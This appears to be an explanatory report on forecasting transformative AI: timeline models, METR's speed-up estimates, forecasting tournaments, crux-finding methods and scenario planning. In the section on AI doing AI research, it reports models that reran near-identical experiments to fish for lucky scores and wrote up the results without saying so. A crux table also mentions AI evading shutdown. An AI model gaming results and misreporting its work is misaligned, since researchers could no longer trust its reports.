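Extrapolating at a constant doubling time would give later dates. In April 2026, the best 80% horizon was an hour and a half, which is 10.4 doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's date is over a year earlier because the model allows the trend to steepen and includes feedback from AI doing AI research.

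AI speeds up its own development by writing code and helping choose experiments, which lets researchers improve their training methods faster. Better methods get more ability out of the same chips, and the resulting models do more of the research, so the cycle repeats. Companies still need people and computing power, so the forecasting model also uses forecasts of how fast those will grow. Slow growth in either can hold the cycle back. If coding were half the work of research and AI made it instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast.

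By August 2026, the group preferred to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. This avoids guessing which benchmark horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the starting uplift was 1.2, it has to grow from 0.2, and the date moves a year later. Estimates of the starting uplift spanned a wider range than 1.2 to 2, because AI companies' employees reported much larger gains than METR had measured in a controlled study.

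### The revision of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which they define roughly as the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given an even chance of reaching that point before 2029. The group called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development.

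They updated the model by running it many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because this meant slower growth between May and November than in most of the matching runs. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

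Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate treats that estimate as correct. But the model gave a speed-up this large a probability of under 4%, which is a reason to doubt the estimate as well as the model. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up half the time if it were real, and one time in ten if it were not. Someone who thought the speed-up had a 4% chance of being real before seeing METR's report should then raise that to 17%. People who already thought the model too cautious would end up much higher.

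The estimate may be too high. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure for Anthropic's total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. But its researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

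The group has also scored its own predictions, which few forecasters do in such detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numbers in their scenario *AI 2027* with what happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. The result depends on how they weight the predictions. Grouping them into categories gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%.

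The authors graded their own work and chose the weighting, but they had published the numbers in advance, so a critic can repeat the grading. By November they estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true, because a scenario can be too fast on most measures and too slow on one, but the speed-up is the measure that matters most for their forecasts.

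### Can AI do AI research yet?

Researchers can test the feedback assumption directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper on the technique and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time for experiments.

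GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15% after adjusting for that. The gain also seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up was straightforward about this. Fable 5's working notes describe its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

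Two newer models also failed to match the paper's result, even though they probably had the paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reimplementing the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. So part of the difficulty is implementing an idea, in addition to coming up with it.

This finding comes from one task based on one paper, and Owen and Bye expect recent models to do far better than those of a year earlier. However, other evidence supports the finding. In the case studies that *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is based on, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had been working on those questions rejected both results.

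None of this contradicts METR's estimate of faster progress, because AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was only a pilot, and its task had a clear measure of success, which is where AI helps most.

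The experiments therefore support a weaker version of the feedback than the one the November forecasts depend on. AI already speeds up the parts of research where a program can check the result. A superhuman AI researcher would also have to choose good questions and report honestly when an idea has failed. Epoch AI's test gives little sign that AI was close to this in October 2026, although a single test cannot show how fast it is getting closer.

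### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, lets researchers compare expert judgement with outcomes. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who answer short-range questions accurately tend to hold particular views about the distant future.

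Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read and discussed another team's reasoning. Participants were paid for good forecasts and persuasive arguments, and the process took months. The superforecasters and experts hardly converged on AI. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

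Neither ignorance of the other side's case nor lack of effort can explain most of the eightfold gap, because the participants had read each other's arguments and had money at stake.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI achieved:

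| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four resulted from the same unexpectedly rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Each outcome in the table, taken alone, favours the experts by a factor of two to four.

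Superforecasters are often right to expect slow change, as they were on green technology. Experts predicted that by 2024 machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters were also closer on the price of hydrogen made with renewable power. Their caution about new technology improved their scores on green technology but lowered them on AI, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Even a planner who generally trusts superforecasters therefore has reason to expect faster AI progress than they predict.

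Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone who departs from a trend should be able to explain why, because on average these departures did not improve accuracy.

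Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, since errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. A median cannot remove an error that most people share, and most participants underestimated AI.

### The expert panel

The institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel similar questions every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and a sample of the public for comparison. Asking the same people a question repeatedly shows whether they change their minds.

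In spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, as judged by a vote of the panel, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

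Panellists also expected AI to affect society more by 2040 than they had the previous summer. They rated the effect on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were modest, and 74% of people stayed within one point of their earlier answer. But superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as experts', which closed about half the gap between the two groups. Months of argument in the tournament had not brought them that much closer on extinction risk.

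The panel's forecasts of technical progress have been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it looks in percentage terms, because the section has only 15 problems and 33% means solving five, but the experts had expected that level to take five years.

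In April 2026, the panel forecast the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The record then was an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

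A trend line would have done better. From a starting horizon of an hour and a half, even METR's slowest doubling time gives 3.7 hours by the end of December, and the 131-day rate gives 5.8. The panel's longer-range forecast departs further from the trend. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and growing from 3.4 hours to 8 by then implies about one doubling every three years. METR had never found an average slower than one every seven months. Experts might have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or money, but it would have to be sudden and severe. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

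Forecasters missed the Navier–Stokes solution by a wider margin. The squared error of their 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem is 0.95², or 0.90, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 20% would have scored 0.64, and one of 50% would have scored 0.25. The wording of such a question can matter as much as the probability. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before awarding one, so forecasters could have safely ruled out AI *winning* a prize in 2026 even if a proof had been certain.

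### From short-range scores to questions decades away

In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate short-range forecasters therefore did not share a view of the long run that others could adopt.

A weak connection could still exist. With 169 people, researchers cannot reliably distinguish a correlation below about 0.15 from zero, and the participants were all fairly skilled, which makes differences in skill harder to link to anything else. But a strong connection would probably have shown up, so neither the concerned nor the sceptical can yet cite a better forecasting record as a reason to believe them about extinction.

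A method that scores well over three years may not work over eighty. In the tournament, a rule that predicts no change beat individual forecasters, but it gives zero probability to AGI, extinction and every other event that has never happened. It scored well because it was tested on questions where the status quo often holds. Trend extrapolation has a similar limit. Forecasters can use it to estimate when a time horizon will reach a month, but not whether people will keep control of systems that work unsupervised for that long.

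The questions due in 2030 will help a little in comparing superforecasters with experts. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09, which is very weak evidence.

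Scores are more useful for testing the reasons behind a distant date. Two panellists may both expect AGI in 2050, one because they think technical progress in AI will soon slow, the other because they think systems that can do every kind of office work cheaply will take decades to build. If the 80% time horizon passes eight hours in 2027, the first panellist has lost their main reason for the date, while the second can reasonably keep 2050. Nobody can tell which of them should update unless both wrote down their reasons beforehand.

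## Questions on which opponents would change their minds

Forecasters who disagree can record their reasons and also which future observations would change their minds, and by how much. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger dispute. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but two opponents can pick a question that will have an answer by 2030 and agree now on what each answer would mean.

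### Measuring a crux

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose Carla worries that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 and Simon doesn't. They consider a crux that will have an answer by 2030, and give these made-up figures:

| | Carla | Simon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 50% | 5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 28% | 1% | 27 points |
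| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 12% | 0.05% | 11.95 points |
| Chance of catastrophe as things stand | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |

Each person's current forecast is the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For Carla, that is 50% × 28% + 50% × 12%, or 20%.

How much the gap should shrink on average depends on whose odds on the crux you use. Carla's odds give an expected gap of 50% × 27 + 50% × 11.95, or about 19.5 points, which is hardly an improvement. Simon's give 5% × 27 + 95% × 11.95, or about 12.7 points.

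The two answers differ because nobody can expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average. If Carla expected to be more worried in 2030, she should raise her 20% now. So she can expect the gap to shrink only if she expects Simon's forecast to rise, and she expects it to reach about 0.5% on average. Simon expects Carla's forecast to fall to 12.8% on average, since he thinks the crux probably won't happen.

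One sceptic's forecast in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues broke this rule. The sceptic had put the risk at one in a hundred million, then noticed a 50% chance that they would change this forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They concluded that the forecast was too low and raised it tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

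The same rule limits the chance a sceptic can give to a large rise in their own estimate. Someone whose estimate is now 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will be 1% in 2030, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%.

### The institute's formulas

Value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another. Rosenberg and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, measure the size of a change from probability q to probability p as

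**D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))**

with logarithms to base 10. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and D is the improvement they should expect from using p instead of q if p is right. If C is the crux and U the catastrophe, the value of information is

**VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))**

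This comes to 0.0089 for Carla and 0.00037 for Simon. Simon's figure is tiny because he is already almost certain, so he can expect to learn little from any question. The researchers therefore also divide each value by the highest possible value for that forecaster, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux provides 4% of this maximum for Carla and 11% for Simon.

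Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But D is almost nine times larger for the second change. The first change scores higher only when D is rescaled as a share of the maximum, at about 5% against 0.8%.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, shows how far an answer would narrow a disagreement. The gap between two forecasts a and b is G = D(a, b) + D(b, a), and

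**VOD = G now − [P(C) × G if C + P(not C) × G if not C]**

Here P(C) is a compromise between the two people's probabilities, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. Carla's odds of 1 to 1 and Simon's of 1 to 19 combine to about 1 to 4.4, or 18.7%. At that probability, resolving the crux would close 34% of the disagreement as measured by G, or 26% as measured in percentage points. A negative percentage means that the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

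### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents investigate a question together. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change its mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. They most often reported a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. All of them had finished their projects, so the survey missed any that broke down in hostility.

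The Forecasting Research Institute ran its collaboration in April and May 2023, after the 2022 tournament, in which neither side materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

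Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four others.

The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence was due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because they thought governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

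The institute picked people for their extreme views, so the gap between the medians is partly a product of recruitment. It chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and concerned people whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. In the tournament, which did not select people this way, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differed about eightfold. People with extreme views may also be unusually hard to persuade, so moderates might have converged more.

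Recruiting people whose views are far apart makes sense for finding cruxes, however, because they have the most disagreement to explain. The groups were also less uniform than one might expect from their labels. The sceptics' final forecasts went as high as 2%, while the concerned group's ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the lasting disagreement. One was that the groups had not engaged properly or had failed to understand each other. Readers of the tournament's results had suggested this because they thought many superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before.

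At the end of the collaboration, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents wrote. In its summary, the report calls this moderate evidence against the explanation, but in its conclusion it calls the evidence strong. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Still, after 80 hours of engagement, it is hard to believe that a few more hours would have closed a gap this large.

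### What the answers in 2030 could change

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, their forecasts should have converged once they assumed the same answer to a question about 2030, but they mostly did not.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of "yes": concerned, sceptics | Catastrophe if yes or no: concerned | Catastrophe if yes or no: sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
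|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25% or 23% | 1% or 0.1% | 5.4% narrower |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40% or 19% | 0.2% or 0.12% | 2.1% narrower |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28% or 17% | 1% or 0.02% | 0.6% narrower |
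| World output grows over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43%, 2% | 26% or 20% | 0.5% or 0.1% | 5.3% wider |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6% or 32% | 0.1% or 0.1% | 10.3% wider |

Every figure is a median, so the numbers in a row can come from different people. The last column gives the median for the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, measured with G.

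The METR question was the best crux for 49 of those pairs, counting both versions that participants answered. In the median pair, a sceptic the report calls Blake was at 0.2% and a concerned participant, Yael, was at 22.9%. Learning the answer should narrow their disagreement by about 5%, or roughly one of the 22.7 percentage points between them.

The 5% comes from averaging Yael's and Blake's odds, so neither of them would expect exactly that. The gap will on average stay the same by Yael's odds but fall to about 20.9 points by Blake's, since Blake thinks METR is less likely to find such abilities and expects Yael to be reassured. Most of the 5% comes from the concerned group lowering its forecast if METR finds nothing, although a positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold.

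Whether alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI act as intended) would change their minds was the most informative 2030 question for the concerned group, but uninformative for the median sceptic. If the researchers don't change their minds, the concerned group will become more worried and the sceptics' views will stay the same. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Participants probably assumed that something important must have happened if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds, rather than planning to defer to them.

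Some favourite topics of debate were poor cruxes. Faster American economic growth by 2030, or a law requiring companies to test AI before release, would not have changed the median forecast in either group. Explosive world growth by 2070 was very informative to the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, for instance because such powerful AI could become dangerous. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, some because it would show that people could control powerful AI.

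These rankings are fragile. When the researchers randomly redrew their samples, the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but much of the order among the sceptics' questions was noise. Conditional forecasts can also change when people spend more time on them. One question was about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When participants spent an hour on the question, the median was 17%, which was lower than the group's starting forecast.

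People may also imagine different events when they read the same wording. If the question is about METR reporting that an AI can evade shutdown, a worried person may picture the AI resisting a government, while a sceptic pictures a technicality in a laboratory test. They would then seem to disagree about what the finding means, though they might react the same way to any actual finding.

### Agreement over a thousand years

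The groups might also have differed about the more distant future, and here the researchers found substantial evidence. They asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The medians were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
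| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The last row differs from the sum of the others because medians don't have to add up. The sceptics expected almost as much trouble as the concerned group, but much later. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, so doubts about AI's capability don't explain the difference in timing. But the sceptics expected people to remain essential for some important tasks and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI and then not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

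The two groups' views differ more than the 30% and 40% suggest, because those figures cover a set of very different outcomes. Before 2100, extinction accounts for roughly 15 of the concerned group's 35 percentage points, but less than 0.1 of the sceptics' 7.6. The groups also disagree about whether AI will kill most of humanity, not just about whether anyone would survive. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%. An agreement that depends on dangers after 2200 is also little help to a funder deciding what to do this decade.

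### Different standards of evidence

The remaining explanation was that the groups disagree about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent than they are.

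Rosenberg and colleagues saw signs of this in how people argued, but did not test it. A reader of the institute's forum post pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If its members trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they like. The researchers could find out by running the same exercise on an unrelated dispute.

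The concerned group also has a harder task in any such exchange, because only it predicts a break with precedent. Another reader noted that nobody has built AGI, no cheap and easily copied technology has killed more than a million people, and no supply chain runs entirely without human help. Someone replied that this doesn't excuse a failure to persuade. They argued that if an argument barely changes the views of intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably not good enough, though they would have seen it differently if the superforecasters had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%.

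That reply is somewhat persuasive against the view that the case for AI risk should convince every reasonable listener. But those forecasting records come from short-range questions, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about 2100. The historical record is also less one-sided than the list suggests, since people concerned about AI can cite the animals that died out after humans arrived. Both sides then have to explain why AI resembles their precedent.

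### Looking for better questions

The best questions about 2030 may not have occurred to anyone in the collaboration. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who each named events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either outright or given an earlier event, so the answers formed a branching tree.

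The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters judged how informative they were. They compared 13 of these with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. If the two sources were equally informative, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

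The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. Its answer would give the judges 6.3% of the information an oracle could. The second most informative, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5% of adults from voting. The most informative platform question, at 0.28%, was whether a project to align very advanced AI would succeed.

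Platform users mostly choose questions that interest them in their own right, so the comparison was not demanding. There were also only eight judges, and they were relatively sceptical about AI risk, while the experts were highly concerned, so the study can't show whether a question appeals to superforecasters because they forecast well or because they are sceptical. The ninefold gain is also small in absolute terms. Even the best questions leave more than 90% of the uncertainty in place, and the top two would alert people only after AI had done serious harm.

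### A crux that 2026 answered

AI appears to have already settled at least one of the collaboration's questions for 2030. The question was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. "Responsible" meant that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI that November both appear to meet this test, though a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy is to decide.

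In 2023, the median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The sceptics therefore thought the outcome twice as likely, the opposite of what one might expect. By their own conditional forecasts, neither group should now change its mind much about catastrophe. The median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's figure was 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it didn't.

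They may not have stuck to this. During the collaboration, concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered those forecasts within weeks as policymakers began to pay attention. The institute could ask all 22 people again now instead of waiting for 2030. If the Navier–Stokes solution alarmed people who had said it would not, their other conditional forecasts deserve less trust too.

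Another question is whether an AI will forecast more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics gave it 19%. Both figures now look low, because forecasting programs came close to matching a team of professionals in summer 2026. However, the question's wording requires a contest in 2030.

### What two rival camps could agree on

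In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, published a joint essay with three writers of *AI 2027* and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft.

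*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk, relies on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that when AI takes over one task, people will mostly move to others, and that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately because other bottlenecks will remain.

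They also agree that AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and yet, even at the end of 2029, sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris. They want developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to examine AI systems, and governments to build their own expertise. They oppose giving today's AI control over critical systems and think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

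A government can act on these recommendations without deciding who is right, which makes them more useful to it than another debate about dates. But the two sides still disagree about timelines. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They think strong AGI would need long feedback from the real world, while the *AI 2027* camp expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. The two sides also disagree about whether other safeguards could contain a superhuman AI that nobody has managed to align.

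Both camps accept that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. This is nearly true by definition, since they define strong AGI as AI that adapts to new work better than people do. However, Narayanan and Kapoor add that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful, so they are clear about what would prove them wrong. A government that waited for that evidence, though, would have no time left to prepare.

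Parts of the common ground may no longer hold. The essay says that AI will probably not be able to "independently discover new science" by early 2029. The Navier–Stokes solution is hard to reconcile with this, unless "science" excludes mathematics or "independently" requires the AI to choose its own problem. The essay defines neither term. The camps also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but by November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

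The essay's writers said they were working on measurements that would distinguish their two futures early. A commenter proposed testing these on a case in which, by 2027, AI does 60% to 70% of AI research tasks but people still supply the new ideas. This would probably make a poor crux, because both camps already expect the human part of the work to limit progress. They disagree about what happens once AI does all of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Opponents could therefore look for signs that would appear before full automation, such as whether each additional research task AI takes over speeds up progress more than the last, and write down their forecasts before the next measurement.

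## Comparing strategies across scenarios

People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can still look for policies that would work whichever of them is right. Scenario planning is a systematic way to do this. Planners describe several possible futures, called scenarios, and ask how a strategy would fare in each. They don't first have to settle which scenario is most likely, whereas forecasters estimate how probable each one is.

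*Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces scenario planning to government agencies in the US and France in the 1950s. Companies took it up after the 1973 oil crisis, which Royal Dutch Shell had handled well with the help of scenarios. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using it.

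### Building a set of scenarios

Planners begin with the variables that matter most and are hardest to predict. For AI, these might be the arrival date, the speed of change, the number of leading developers and the role of government. If each variable has two values, such as arrival by 2030 or after 2040, the four variables combine into 16 scenarios.

Planners drop combinations that make little sense. They might decide that no single developer could keep its lead if change took decades, which removes four futures. They might also decide that a government could not take control of AI development by 2030, which removes another three. They then test each strategy in the remaining nine. Both rules are judgements, so someone who rejects either one will test strategies against a different set of futures.

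The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield in which five variables had 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield therefore examined the variables one at a time, but this can miss how they interact. For example, most people worried about AI would rather have AGI in 20 years than in five, but they might prefer it sooner if AI turned out to be easy to align.

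Another study, by Kilian and colleagues, had 14 variables with more than 15 million possible combinations. The researchers asked experts to forecast each variable, then used a computer to find four clusters of answers that fitted together. This makes the problem manageable, but as Convergence Analysis points out, the clusters predict the future only as well as the experts do.

Planners also have to decide what counts as success. A policy that holds the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year may look good in every scenario that ends in 2040, but the risk over a century would be 63%. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends strategies that would keep lowering the annual risk.

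### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on the odds

Suppose a funder must choose between an emergency programme to secure AI systems, a long-term programme to train researchers and build institutions, and a mix of the two. The scores below are made up. One camp gives a fast future a 70% chance, and the other gives it 20%.

| Plan | Score in a fast future | Score in a slow future | Expected score at 70% fast | Expected score at 20% fast | Largest regret |
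|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6 |
| B: long-term | 0 | 8 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 10 |
| C: mixed | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 3 |

The 70% camp prefers the emergency programme and the 20% camp prefers the long-term one. Both rank the mixed programme a close second, scoring it 0.9 points below the favourite in the 70% camp and 0.2 points below in the 20% camp. Either camp would lose much more if the other imposed its favourite.

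Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score any plan could get in the future that happens. The mixed programme falls 3 points short of the best plan in a fast future and 2 points short in a slow one, so its largest regret is 3. People who want to limit their largest regret can choose it without assigning probabilities to the futures.

The mixed programme is also the best plan for anyone who gives the fast future a probability between 22% and 57%. Two people whose estimates are 25% and 55% should therefore choose the same plan, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement about the probability.

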